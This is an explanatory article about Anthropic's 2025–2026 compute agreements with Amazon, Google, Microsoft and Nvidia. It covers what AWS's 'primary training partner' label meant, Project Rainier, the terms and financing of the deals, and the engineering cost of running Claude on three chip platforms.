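# Anthropic's 2025 cloud deals with Google and Microsoft, and AWS's role as primary compute partner

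## Why was AWS called Anthropic's primary compute partner?

Anthropic, an American AI company founded in January 2021, develops the Claude family of AI models. It has rented computing capacity for those models from several large cloud companies, and since September 2023 it has described Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the primary one. By October 2025 it was calling AWS its "primary training partner and cloud provider", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic signs multi-billion dollar Google deal*. That month and the next, Anthropic agreed to buy very large amounts of capacity from Google and Microsoft, but it kept describing AWS this way.

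Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that AI models run on. A developer needs it for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A young company can hardly build data centres on that scale itself, so it rents from companies that already have them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out GPUs, the general type of AI chip sold mainly by Nvidia. All three also design their own chips. Amazon has Trainium and an older line for inference called Inferentia, and Google has the TPU, or Tensor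 Processing Unit. At the time of the FTC report, neither Amazon nor Google sold these chips, so a developer who wanted Trainium had to be an AWS customer. Companies usually measure large compute deals in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because a data centre can run only as many chips as it can power.

### Two labels in fourteen months

Google had a similar title before Amazon did. On 3 February 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had selected it as its "preferred cloud provider", and that it intended to build TPU and GPU clusters that Anthropic planned to use to train and deploy its systems. In its own notice that day, Anthropic (2023) called Google Cloud only "its cloud provider". According to Meyer (2023), in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*, Google also invested $300 million for a reported 10% stake.

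Less than eight months later, on 25 September 2023, Amazon and Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, and that AWS would become Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", which included safety research and the development of future models. Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS, but this plan was weaker than an obligation, and the companies attached no date to it. Anthropic also said it would build, train and deploy its future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and help Amazon develop later versions of both. It made a long-term commitment to offer its models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that gives businesses access to models from several developers.

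Anthropic's spending commitment was firmer. Press accounts cited by FTC staff put it at $4 billion of purchases from AWS over five years, the same sum as Amazon's maximum investment. The staff call this arrangement circular spending, because much of the investor's money comes back to it as cloud revenue. The arrangement also lowers the investor's risk. One unnamed cloud company in the study reasoned internally that if its AI partner ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the capacity or use it itself.

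The second label dates from November 2024. Amazon invested another $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its "primary training partner" while keeping it as its primary cloud provider. In return, Anthropic agreed to train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, though it had already said it would do so, in nearly the same words, in September 2023.

Silicon UK described reports from that same month that Amazon had made the use of its own chips for training a condition of the new money. If those reports were right, Amazon probably did not regard the first promise as settled. The state of the hardware may partly explain why the promise was made twice. *AWS Building Trainium-Powered Supercomputer with Anthropic* (Parisi, 2024) reported that AWS made servers with Trainium2, the second generation of the chip, generally available only in December 2024.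 Until then, Anthropic was limited in how far it could move its largest training runs.

Amazon had its own reasons to want the word "training". At least one cloud company told FTC staff, or wrote in documents they read, that it saw its partnership as a way to make sure a major developer was not training solely on a competitor's chips. The staff did not name the company, which could have been Google or Microsoft, but the remark fits Amazon's position well. As late as April 2025, the analyst Daniel Newman said in an interview for *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025) that Trainium and Inferentia had so far been most successful inside Amazon itself. A leading AI developer training its models on Trainium was therefore valuable advertising for Amazon.

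Anthropic began working on chips with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium, in 2022, before either label was in use. Anthropic's engineers asked for access to Trainium and declined the usual guidance. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, told Goldman that he got access on a Friday, tried to run a few small neural networks, found that some basic functions were faulty, and sent back a list of problems. Brown said that by 2025 the two teams discussed everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of the next generation of chips. A new chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver, so Annapurna has to guess what models will need two or three years ahead, and a frontier developer can improve that guess. Anthropic was also writing Trainium kernels, the small programs that control a chip's calculations at the lowest level. At Amazon's conference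 in December 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models, ran 60% faster on Trainium2 than its baseline. The collaboration continued in 2026, when Amazon said that feedback from Claude's training workloads was influencing future Trainium designs.

This work ties the two companies together in a way that an investment does not. FTC staff point out that Amazon's software for programming Trainium works only with Amazon's chips. A developer who leaves therefore has to rewrite its hardware-specific code as well as change cloud providers.

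### Primary, but never exclusive

Neither announcement made AWS the only supplier. In Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, the company's own post of September 2023, it wrote that it would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions" for training and deployment. Google was the most obvious of those existing solutions, and it did not go away. It agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion more. On 8 November, six weeks after the Amazon deal, came Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023), with the news that Anthropic would use the latest TPUs, the v5e, for inference. Google added that the two companies had worked closely since Anthropic's founding in 2021. (Anthropic had been an AWS customer since the same year.)

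The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a better source than press releases because it could demand contracts and internal documents. In 2024 it examined whether either investor had gained enough influence over Anthropic for the partnership to count as a merger. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes AWS's supply of compute as "non-exclusive", and uses the same word for Anthropic's commitment to Bedrock and for Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services. It also reports that Amazon invested the first $4 billion in two parts, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, both as notes that could convert only into non-voting shares. The CMA closed the case because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' share of supply were too small to give it jurisdiction, so it never decided whether Amazon had material influence.

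The CMA did reach a view on Google. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it called Google a "major supplier" of compute to Anthropic, again on non-exclusive terms. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, partly because Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply so as not to depend on a single supplier. If the CMA was right, Anthropic was deliberately keeping a second large supplier while calling AWS its primary one.

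Anthropic told the CMA what percentage of its compute came from AWS and from Google, at least for 2023, but the CMA redacted the figures at the companies' request. The closest public substitute for measuring AWS's lead over Google is the spending commitments that FTC staff collected from press reports. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, before any addition in November 2024, and at least $3 billion with Google. The comparison is rough because the two contracts may have run for different lengths of time and the commitments are only minimums, but it suggests that Google was a good deal more than a backup.

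FTC staff studied three partnerships, Anthropic's two and Microsoft's with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft had been OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider" since 2019 and had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. Anthropic never gave any company such a position. However, the FTC staff found that "multiple" partnerships put conditions or restrictions on the developer's dealings with other cloud providers or companies. Since the study covered only three partnerships, at least one of Anthropic's must have been among them. The public version of the report does not identify which one, or what the conditions were.

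In the same report, under brand association, FTC staff give the example of a partnership that "provides for" the cloud company to be described as the developer's primary cloud provider. They add that the terms of such branding were a point of negotiation in at least one partnership. Their footnote for the example cites the September 2023 press release, not a confidential contract, so the passage does not prove that Anthropic was obliged to use the phrase. It is still a good reason to treat "primary" as a label with commercial value to Amazon that Anthropic could offer in a negotiation, as well as a description of where Anthropic's computing took place.

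### Project Rainier

By late 2025, a very large computing cluster also supported the label. AWS announced in December 2024 that it was building Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips, with Anthropic, and declared it fully operational on 29 October 2025.

Amazon describes the cluster as built from Trainium2 servers with 16 chips each. Fast direct links called NeuronLink join four servers into an UltraServer, whose 64 chips can exchange data without the delay of passing through external network switches. A slower network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects the UltraServers within and between data centres. This design puts the fastest links where chips exchange data most intensively, while letting the cluster spread over many buildings. At its launch, Rainier had nearly 500,000 chips and, according to Amazon, more than five times the computing power Anthropic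 had used to train its previous models.

Published details of Project Rainier conflict on the number of servers and their location. Amazon wrote of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but 500,000 chips at 64 per UltraServer make only about 7,800. The phrase would fit the ordinary 16-chip servers, of which there would be about 31,000. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) puts all of the nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings on one campus in Indiana, where AWS reportedly planned 23 more buildings and a total of over 2.2 GW. Albergotti's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Semafor, 2025) lists sites in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, citing a person familiar with the matter. Amazon calls the Indiana location "one of the Project Rainier sites", which supports Albergotti's account of multiple sites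 but does not settle how many chips each held.

The most important discrepancy is over the number of chips in use. Albergotti reported on launch day that Claude was already running on a million Trainium2 chips, and the summary at the top of Amazon's page has the same claim. Further down, however, the page describes Claude running on more than a million chips "by the end of the year" as an expectation. In *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model*, a Reuters report of the same day, Kachwala (2025) wrote that Rainier had nearly half a million chips and that Anthropic was to scale up to more than a million across AWS by the end of 2025. The safest interpretation seems to be that the million was a target in October and covered all the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used at AWS, whether or not they belonged to Rainier. Albergotti's power figure of roughly a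 gigawatt may also refer to the planned million chips and not to the half-million already installed.

Albergotti also found that Anthropic used most of the chips for inference. It used a portion for training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more users were sending requests to Claude. This is sensible, because a company that rents enough chips for its busiest hours has spare ones at night that it can use for training. But it means that the biggest machine AWS had built for its "primary training partner" was used mostly for inference.

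A few sentences in one news story are limited evidence, especially since they describe the cluster around its launch and do not give the size of the "portion". Even a minority of half a million chips is a lot of training capacity. But taken at face value, the report rules out the most natural reading of the label, that Anthropic trains on AWS and serves customers from other clouds. In November 2024, Anthropic promised to "train and deploy" on Amazon's chips, and deployment seems to have taken the larger share. "Training partner" fits the work on chip design and kernels better than it fits the daily use of Rainier.

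The label also does not establish that most of Anthropic's training took place at AWS. Albergotti does not say where the company ran any training that could not stop every morning. It may have used Google's TPUs. Google Cloud (2025) announced its much larger agreement with Anthropic six days before Rainier's launch, and said Anthropic chose TPUs partly because it already had experience training and serving its models on them.

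## What did the Google and Microsoft–Nvidia deals commit each side to?

The companies published no contract with either announcement, so readers have to infer each side's obligations from the press notices, which mix firm promises with upper limits and forecasts.

### Google's million TPUs

On 23 October 2025, Anthropic said it planned to expand its use of Google Cloud, "including up to one million TPUs". It said the expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Google Cloud said in its release that the chips were for training and serving the next generations of Claude.

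The announcement contained no number to which an outsider could hold either company. The figure of one million chips is a maximum, so Anthropic could take far fewer. Neither company called the "tens of billions" of dollars a minimum or gave a period over which Anthropic would spend that money. The gigawatt of capacity is a forecast. Google came closest to a promise when it wrote that Anthropic "will have access" to that capacity, but in a legal notice at the end of the release, it classed statements with words like "will" and "plans to" as forward-looking and warned that the events may not happen. Companies routinely attach such notices, so this one doesn't suggest that Google doubted the plan.

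A gigawatt spread over a million chips gives a rough estimate of one kilowatt per chip. If the gigawatt refers to the whole facility's power, that kilowatt has to run the chip, its share of the networking and other equipment, and the cooling. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts facility power at typically 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment, which would leave about 770 watts per chip for that equipment. The true figure is probably higher, because Anthropic expected "well over" a gigawatt in 2026 and did not say when it would reach a million chips.

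Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, since some of that power runs the cooling. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to future generations of GPU. A range of $30–45 billion seems reasonable for a site built in 2025, which is consistent with "tens of billions". The owner of the data centre bears this cost, and a tenant pays it back over several years, along with electricity and the owner's margin.

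Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the million chips directly from Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, for about $10 billion. It would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud for about $42 billion. The purchased chips would go into data centres supplied by two cryptocurrency-mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining. These estimates work out to about $25,000 per chip bought and $70,000 per chip rented, though the rent also covers the building, the power and Google's profit.

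Patel and colleagues estimated that the rental contract accounted for most of the $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) in the third quarter of 2025. If they were right, Anthropic had signed before the end of September, and much of the "tens of billions" was already under contract when the companies announced their "plans". Their firm sells its models to investors, and neither company's announcement gave such a breakdown.

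In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, also for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) repeated the split and added that the TPUs were mainly for training. This fits poorly with Amazon's title of primary training partner, especially given Albergotti's report that Anthropic used most of Project Rainier for inference. However, they made the remark in passing and cited no evidence.

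### Microsoft, Nvidia and $30 billion of Azure

The November agreement had a firmer core. In the joint notice of 18 November, Anthropic (2025) said it had committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with no "up to" before the sum. The companies again gave no period. (The commitment has since grown: Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reported a minimum of $44.9 billion through May 2033.)

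Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of Nvidia servers costs $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. At that rate, $30 billion would pay for a gigawatt for about three and a half years, or less once Microsoft takes a margin. If the servers last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and $30 billion would pay for a little over two years.

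Anthropic also committed to contract additional capacity of "up to one gigawatt". Later in the notice, the companies wrote that Anthropic's compute commitment would "initially be up to one gigawatt" on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, two successive generations that combine Nvidia's central processors with its GPUs. It is unclear whether this is the same gigawatt, whether it includes the $30 billion of Azure capacity, and whether Microsoft would supply all of it. Microsoft and Nvidia published almost identical text, so their versions do not resolve these questions.

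At Bernstein's price of $5.9 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, a gigawatt of Nvidia capacity costing $35 billion would hold about 430,000 GPUs, not a million. So power is a better basis than chip counts for comparing the two deals.

In return, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. A commitment to invest "up to" a sum sets no minimum, and the companies announced neither dates nor conditions.

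Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to work together to adapt Claude to Nvidia's hardware and future Nvidia hardware to Anthropic's workloads. Anthropic already had a similar arrangement with Amazon's Annapurna Labs, but this was its first with Nvidia. Microsoft agreed to offer three Claude models to customers of Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and to keep Claude available in its Copilot assistants. Offering Claude in Foundry was probably very valuable to Anthropic, since it made Claude the only frontier model sold through all three of the largest clouds.

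### Circular financing

Some of the money invested under the November deal can return to the investors. Nvidia and Microsoft will invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys systems from Nvidia to provide that capacity. If both invested the full amount, their money would equal half of Anthropic's Azure commitment. Microsoft also pays Anthropic a smaller amount for its models. The October deal is less circular because Google, a shareholder since 2023, announced no new investment alongside it.

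This is the circular spending that FTC staff saw in Amazon's 2023 deal. Patel and colleagues report critics' claim that Nvidia funds loss-making AI start-ups so that they can buy its chips, and the money returns to Nvidia as revenue. If the critics are right, Nvidia's sales overstate demand from independent customers.

Patel and colleagues think the criticism is misplaced. They think Nvidia is protecting its position with the leading AI developers, and offers them investment because an open price cut would lower its profit margins and alarm its shareholders. That is a plausible account of Nvidia's motive, but it supports part of the criticism, because if the investment works as a discount, Nvidia still reports the full price as revenue. Nvidia does get shares for its money, though, and they may end up worth more than it paid.

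A stronger reply is that Anthropic can pay for the computing with money from its customers. The relevant figures are in Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so when it signed these deals it could not have paid for its computing without investors. In the first half of 2026, the same costs came to 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion. Some of that revenue came from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all buy Anthropic's models. Even so, it is hard to describe a business with these figures as the same few companies passing money back and forth.

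The financing became more closely tied to computing in 2026. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an agreement signed in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions under Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. Broadcom's financing is the most closely tied to computing, because it leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it the rent, through notes of up to $42 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

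The Broadcom notes come closest to what the critics describe, since the lender's money returns to it as rent. Sellers in many industries lend to their buyers, and this does little harm as long as the buyer's income eventually covers the debt. The risk is that demand falls. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes its suppliers billions while its customers can leave at any time. If many left, a supplier that had also invested in Anthropic could lose revenue just as its stake lost value.

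### Why Anthropic wanted three kinds of chip

Anthropic has given several reasons for using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs together, although choosing one supplier would have avoided a lot of engineering. In October 2025 it wrote that the approach let it keep improving Claude while maintaining partnerships across the industry. When it announced another TPU agreement in April 2026, it said more specifically that it could match each workload to the chip that suited it best, and that a mix of platforms gave customers better performance and greater resilience (Anthropic, 2026).

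Price was also a stated reason, at least for the TPUs. Google Cloud said in its release that Anthropic had chosen them for their "price-performance and efficiency". A seller's release is weak evidence for that, but outside estimates support it. Patel and colleagues calculated that renting an Ironwood, the latest TPU at the time, could cost up to 30% less per hour than renting Nvidia's GB200, while its peak speed was about 10% lower. On those figures, a unit of peak computing costs up to about 22% less on the TPU.

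Ibarra and colleagues later tested the chips by running Qwen3.5, an openly downloadable Chinese model. Ironwood cost about $0.18 per million tokens (short pieces of text) when the model produced 100 tokens per second for each user, compared with $0.22 for Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 for its B300. Nvidia's chips stayed ahead in a more compact number format that Ironwood does not support natively. Nvidia's larger GB300 systems were also about 30% better value at moderate response times when they used a more complex way of dividing the work. The tests did not involve Claude, and Google's engineers helped prepare the software. But the results make Anthropic's argument for matching workloads to chips more credible, because neither company's hardware was the cheapest at everything.

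Scarce computing capacity is a reason to use several suppliers, though Anthropic has mostly described it as a risk. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its S-1 that the market for compute is "intensely competitive". Anthropic added that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need capacity for their own AI products and could put those first. Patel and colleagues wrote that Google could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly for lack of power. So it seems likely that no single supplier could have given Anthropic all the capacity it wanted on time, though Anthropic did not say so in either 2025 announcement.

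The idea that these deals gave Anthropic bargaining power is an inference by outsiders. Patel and colleagues argue that AI developers can cut the cost of their Nvidia chips by buying TPUs or threatening to. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before installing any TPUs. The timing of Anthropic's deals is consistent with this theory, since Nvidia offered its investment 26 days after the TPU announcement. But Nvidia had other reasons to want a stake in a fast-growing customer, and the two companies may have been negotiating for months. It is clearer that a developer whose models already run on three platforms can threaten to move work between them more credibly than one that would first have to rewrite its software.

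### Running one model on three platforms

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with the user's text, mostly by multiplying matrices. The weights and the recipe aren't tied to a particular chip, but the software that carries out the recipe is. Engineers need a compiler to turn the model's program into instructions for the chip, and they usually have to write kernels by hand for the slowest steps. They also have to divide the model among tens of chips, which exchange results as they work.

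Each platform has its own tools for this. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed in code Anthropic had published that the company serves Claude partly with Python and JAX, a Google programming library. The XLA compiler translates JAX programs for the TPU. Trainium's tools come from Amazon's Neuron software, to which Anthropic contributes. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic employs former Google compiler specialists, which would help it get more out of TPUs than most outside customers can.

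According to Ibarra and colleagues, preparing Qwen3.5 for Google's new TPU software took hundreds of engineering hours. In one change they describe, Google combined two exchanges of data between chips into one. In tests on another model, DeepSeek-V3, this saved 80 microseconds per layer, or about 4.6 milliseconds over the 58 layers affected, each time the model ran. A developer with several models and three platforms has to repeat this kind of work many times.

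Anthropic also has to make sure that users get equally good answers whichever chip handles their request. It says it holds its versions of Claude to "strict equivalence standards", but it failed to meet them in August and September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of what went wrong, describes three overlapping bugs, two of which affected only TPUs.

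The bug that was not specific to a chip was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the system distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The rate was much lower on Amazon Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent service, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

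On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. Claude began to give high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, and some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The last bug was harder to find. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and chooses among the most likely. It calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's vector processors work natively in 32 bits, and the XLA compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the best candidate was sometimes lost. Anthropic had worked around a symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers thought they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast,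 approximate method of picking the most likely tokens. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

A company with only one kind of chip would also have compiler bugs, but using three adds more places where a bug can go unnoticed and makes users' complaints harder to interpret. McAllister writes that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic must test every infrastructure change on every platform. It also quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse customer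 experience.

Anthropic's S-1 describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns workloads to chips across its cloud providers. Anthropic says the layer took years of significant investment to build, lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. By October 2026 it also covered GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would develop its own chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

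## How did Amazon and analysts describe the shift?

Anthropic called Amazon its primary partner in four large compute announcements between October 2025 and April 2026, three of which were for purchases from other suppliers. Its wording for Amazon's role changed slightly over that period.

### The wording of the label

In the 23 October 2025 announcement of the Google deal, Anthropic wrote that it remained committed to Amazon, "our primary training partner and cloud provider". The phrase ranks Amazon first but does not specify its share of Anthropic's computing or spending. It would still be true if Anthropic did 40% of its training with Amazon and 30% with each of two others. It also does not specify how long Amazon would stay first.

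The 18 November announcement of the Microsoft and Nvidia deal mentioned Amazon only in its last sentence, where Anthropic wrote that Amazon "remains" its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The word "remains" suggests that Anthropic probably meant no change. But earlier wording had put "training partner" first, and the new order allows a stricter reading in which "primary" applies only to "cloud provider" and Amazon is one of several training partners.

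When Anthropic announced its next TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom on 6 April 2026, it repeated the order it had used in November and again mentioned Project Rainier. By then the sentence was standard in its announcements of large purchases from Amazon's competitors. It seems meant at least partly to reassure Amazon and its investors.

Later that month Anthropic announced a new agreement with Amazon and wrote that it continued to choose AWS as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". "Primary" now clearly covers both training and cloud services, but only for workloads that Anthropic considers critical, which the announcement does not list. The "mission-critical" qualifier dates from the first Amazon deal, where it was broad enough to cover future models, and Fortune (2024) quoted it again in March 2024, so its use in 2026 is not evidence of a retreat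 from the 2025 statements. "Continue to choose" describes a decision that Anthropic could reverse, though by then it had also promised AWS a great deal of money.

In June 2026, Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* still described AWS as the company's primary training and cloud partner. Investors could later use the S-1 to rank the suppliers by how much Anthropic owes them. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic owes its largest minimum, $121.3 billion, to Google, and a minimum of $110.0 billion to Amazon, its "primary" provider.

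### Amazon's account

After the Google announcement, an Amazon spokesperson contacted SiliconANGLE to say that the strength of the collaboration with Anthropic "remains unchanged", according to *Anthropic strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Google to access a million TPUs* (2025). The spokesperson said AWS was still Anthropic's primary training partner and primary cloud provider.

AWS announced that Project Rainier was operational six days after the Google deal. In Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025), the firm's analyst Holger Mueller said he thought AWS wanted some of the news coverage during the week of Nvidia's GTC conference. The announcement also came one day before Amazon's quarterly results. Either event would explain the timing as well as a wish to respond to Google would, and AWS had been building the cluster for most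 of a year.

On Amazon's results call of 30 October (*AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025), chief executive Andy Jassy described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed", meaning customers had taken all the capacity on offer. He called it a multibillion-dollar business that had grown 150% in one quarter. He also said only "a small number of very large customers" were using Trainium, and Anthropic was the only one he named. So much of the demand for Trainium2 came from Anthropic.

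On the call, Justin Post of Bank of America asked about demand outside the major customers, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what would make adoption broader, and Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Rainier would expand beyond Anthropic. Jassy answered that Rainier was specific to Anthropic and that other customers would have the chance to use large clusters with Trainium3, the next generation. Nobody mentioned Google's deal. Jassy came closest when he said AWS kept buying Nvidia's chips because no single supplier ever satisfies everybody on every dimension, a reason that could also apply to Anthropic's purchase of TPUs.

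Jassy told Post that Anthropic was training the next version of Claude on Rainier. An investor who heard only that answer, and had not read Albergotti's report on inference the day before, would have thought Rainier was mainly for training. By April 2026, Anthropic had reached the planned one million Trainium2 chips. It said that month that it was using more than a million to train and serve Claude.

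Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on the investment in Anthropic. That was about a third of Amazon's $28.2 billion in pre-tax income for the quarter (Amazon, 2025). The gain came from revaluing the holding, and Amazon received no cash. It probably revalued the holding because a funding round in September had nearly tripled Anthropic's valuation, to $183 billion. Olsavsky told investors that the gain was unrelated to Amazon's ongoing operations.

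By the spring of 2026, Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic, for which it had paid $8 billion, at about $74 billion. That figure was based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, and Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic's valuation had since reached $965 billion. As a shareholder, Amazon gains when Anthropic grows, even if Anthropic uses Google's chips to do so, which gave Amazon a good reason not to complain publicly about the October deal.

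### The case that Anthropic would revive AWS

In the summer of 2025, many investors thought Amazon was losing the AI competition. Microsoft's cloud was adding more revenue each quarter, and AWS was growing at 17.5% a year. *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis article of 3 September, predicted that AWS's growth would pass 20% by the end of the year and called Anthropic Amazon's "savior."

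Ontiveros and colleagues argued that Anthropic would be an anchor customer for AWS, as OpenAI had been for Microsoft, with enough demand to justify building whole data centres. AWS was finishing three campuses with more than 1.3 GW of capacity for Anthropic's training. The analysts thought these campuses were not yet earning meaningful revenue and predicted that AWS's growth would jump once they were.

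They also explained why a leading developer would want a chip with weaker specifications. Nvidia's GB200 had nearly four times Trainium2's peak computing speed and almost three times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. But Trainium2 was cheap enough to offer more bandwidth per dollar of total cost. Anthropic relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Memory bandwidth limits text generation more than computing speed does, so bandwidth per dollar mattered more to Anthropic than peak speed.

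In the same SemiAnalysis article, Ontiveros and colleagues said they believed that Google Cloud was already handling most of Anthropic's inference, and that the new AWS campuses were partly an attempt to win some of it back. Seven weeks later, SiliconANGLE wrote that Amazon provided the "vast majority" of Anthropic's AI processors. Neither published the data behind its claim, but SemiAnalysis tracks data centres and chip shipments, so its estimate deserves more weight. If it was right, AWS was never Anthropic's main supplier for serving customers in 2025, and the October deal expanded a role that Google already had.

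Barclays estimated that Anthropic had added about one percentage point to AWS's growth in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Amazon’s AWS could gain in 4Q if it retains Anthropic, says Barclays* (2025), which summarised the bank's note of 4 September. Insider Monkey's *Analysts Eye Anthropic’s Role in Amazon’s (AMZN) AI Growth Story* attributed the note to the analyst Ross Sandler. Barclays thought the contribution could rise to as much as four points once AWS was earning from both training a future Claude 5 and existing inference. The forecast assumed that most of Anthropic's training stayed on AWS, but Barclays was not sure it would. It had heard "grumblings" about access to Claude through Bedrock and thought the relationship "could be fraying somewhat".

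### Was AWS losing its anchor customer?

In mid-October, about a week before the Google deal, Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies told clients that Anthropic's growing use of TPUs did not reflect well on Trainium. The week of the deal, Karl Keirstead of UBS wrote that there were signs Anthropic could shift toward Google as its primary compute provider. Keirstead's note was more serious for Amazon because AWS held that role. SiliconANGLE reported both notes.

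Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) valued the computing power under discussion in the "high tens of billions of dollars". When the talks were first reported on 21 October, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 2% in after-hours trading and shares in Amazon fell 1%, according to Asianet Newsable. *Google's Massive Anthropic Cloud Deal* (2025) gave 3.5% and 2%, presumably measured at a different time. AWS had also suffered one of its worst outages on 20 October. EMARKETER's *Google, Anthropic partner as AWS faces reliability doubts* connected the two events and said the partnership could put AWS "on notice". But the companies were negotiating before the outage attracted attention, so it is very unlikely to have caused the deal.

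Share-price moves of 1% or 2% are weak evidence about AWS's prospects. In October 2026, Amazon's shares fell 7% after hours on the day it reported its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years, because investors worried about its spending and other parts of the business.

Maginative's *Anthropic Secures 1M Google TPUs While Keeping Amazon as Primary Training Partner* argued that Anthropic's growth would demand more compute than any single vendor could provide, citing internal targets of $20–26 billion in revenue for 2026, up from about $9 billion. Mueller told SiliconANGLE that using several suppliers made Anthropic more resilient. He also called TPUs the most efficient AI platform, which would put them ahead of Amazon's Trainium.

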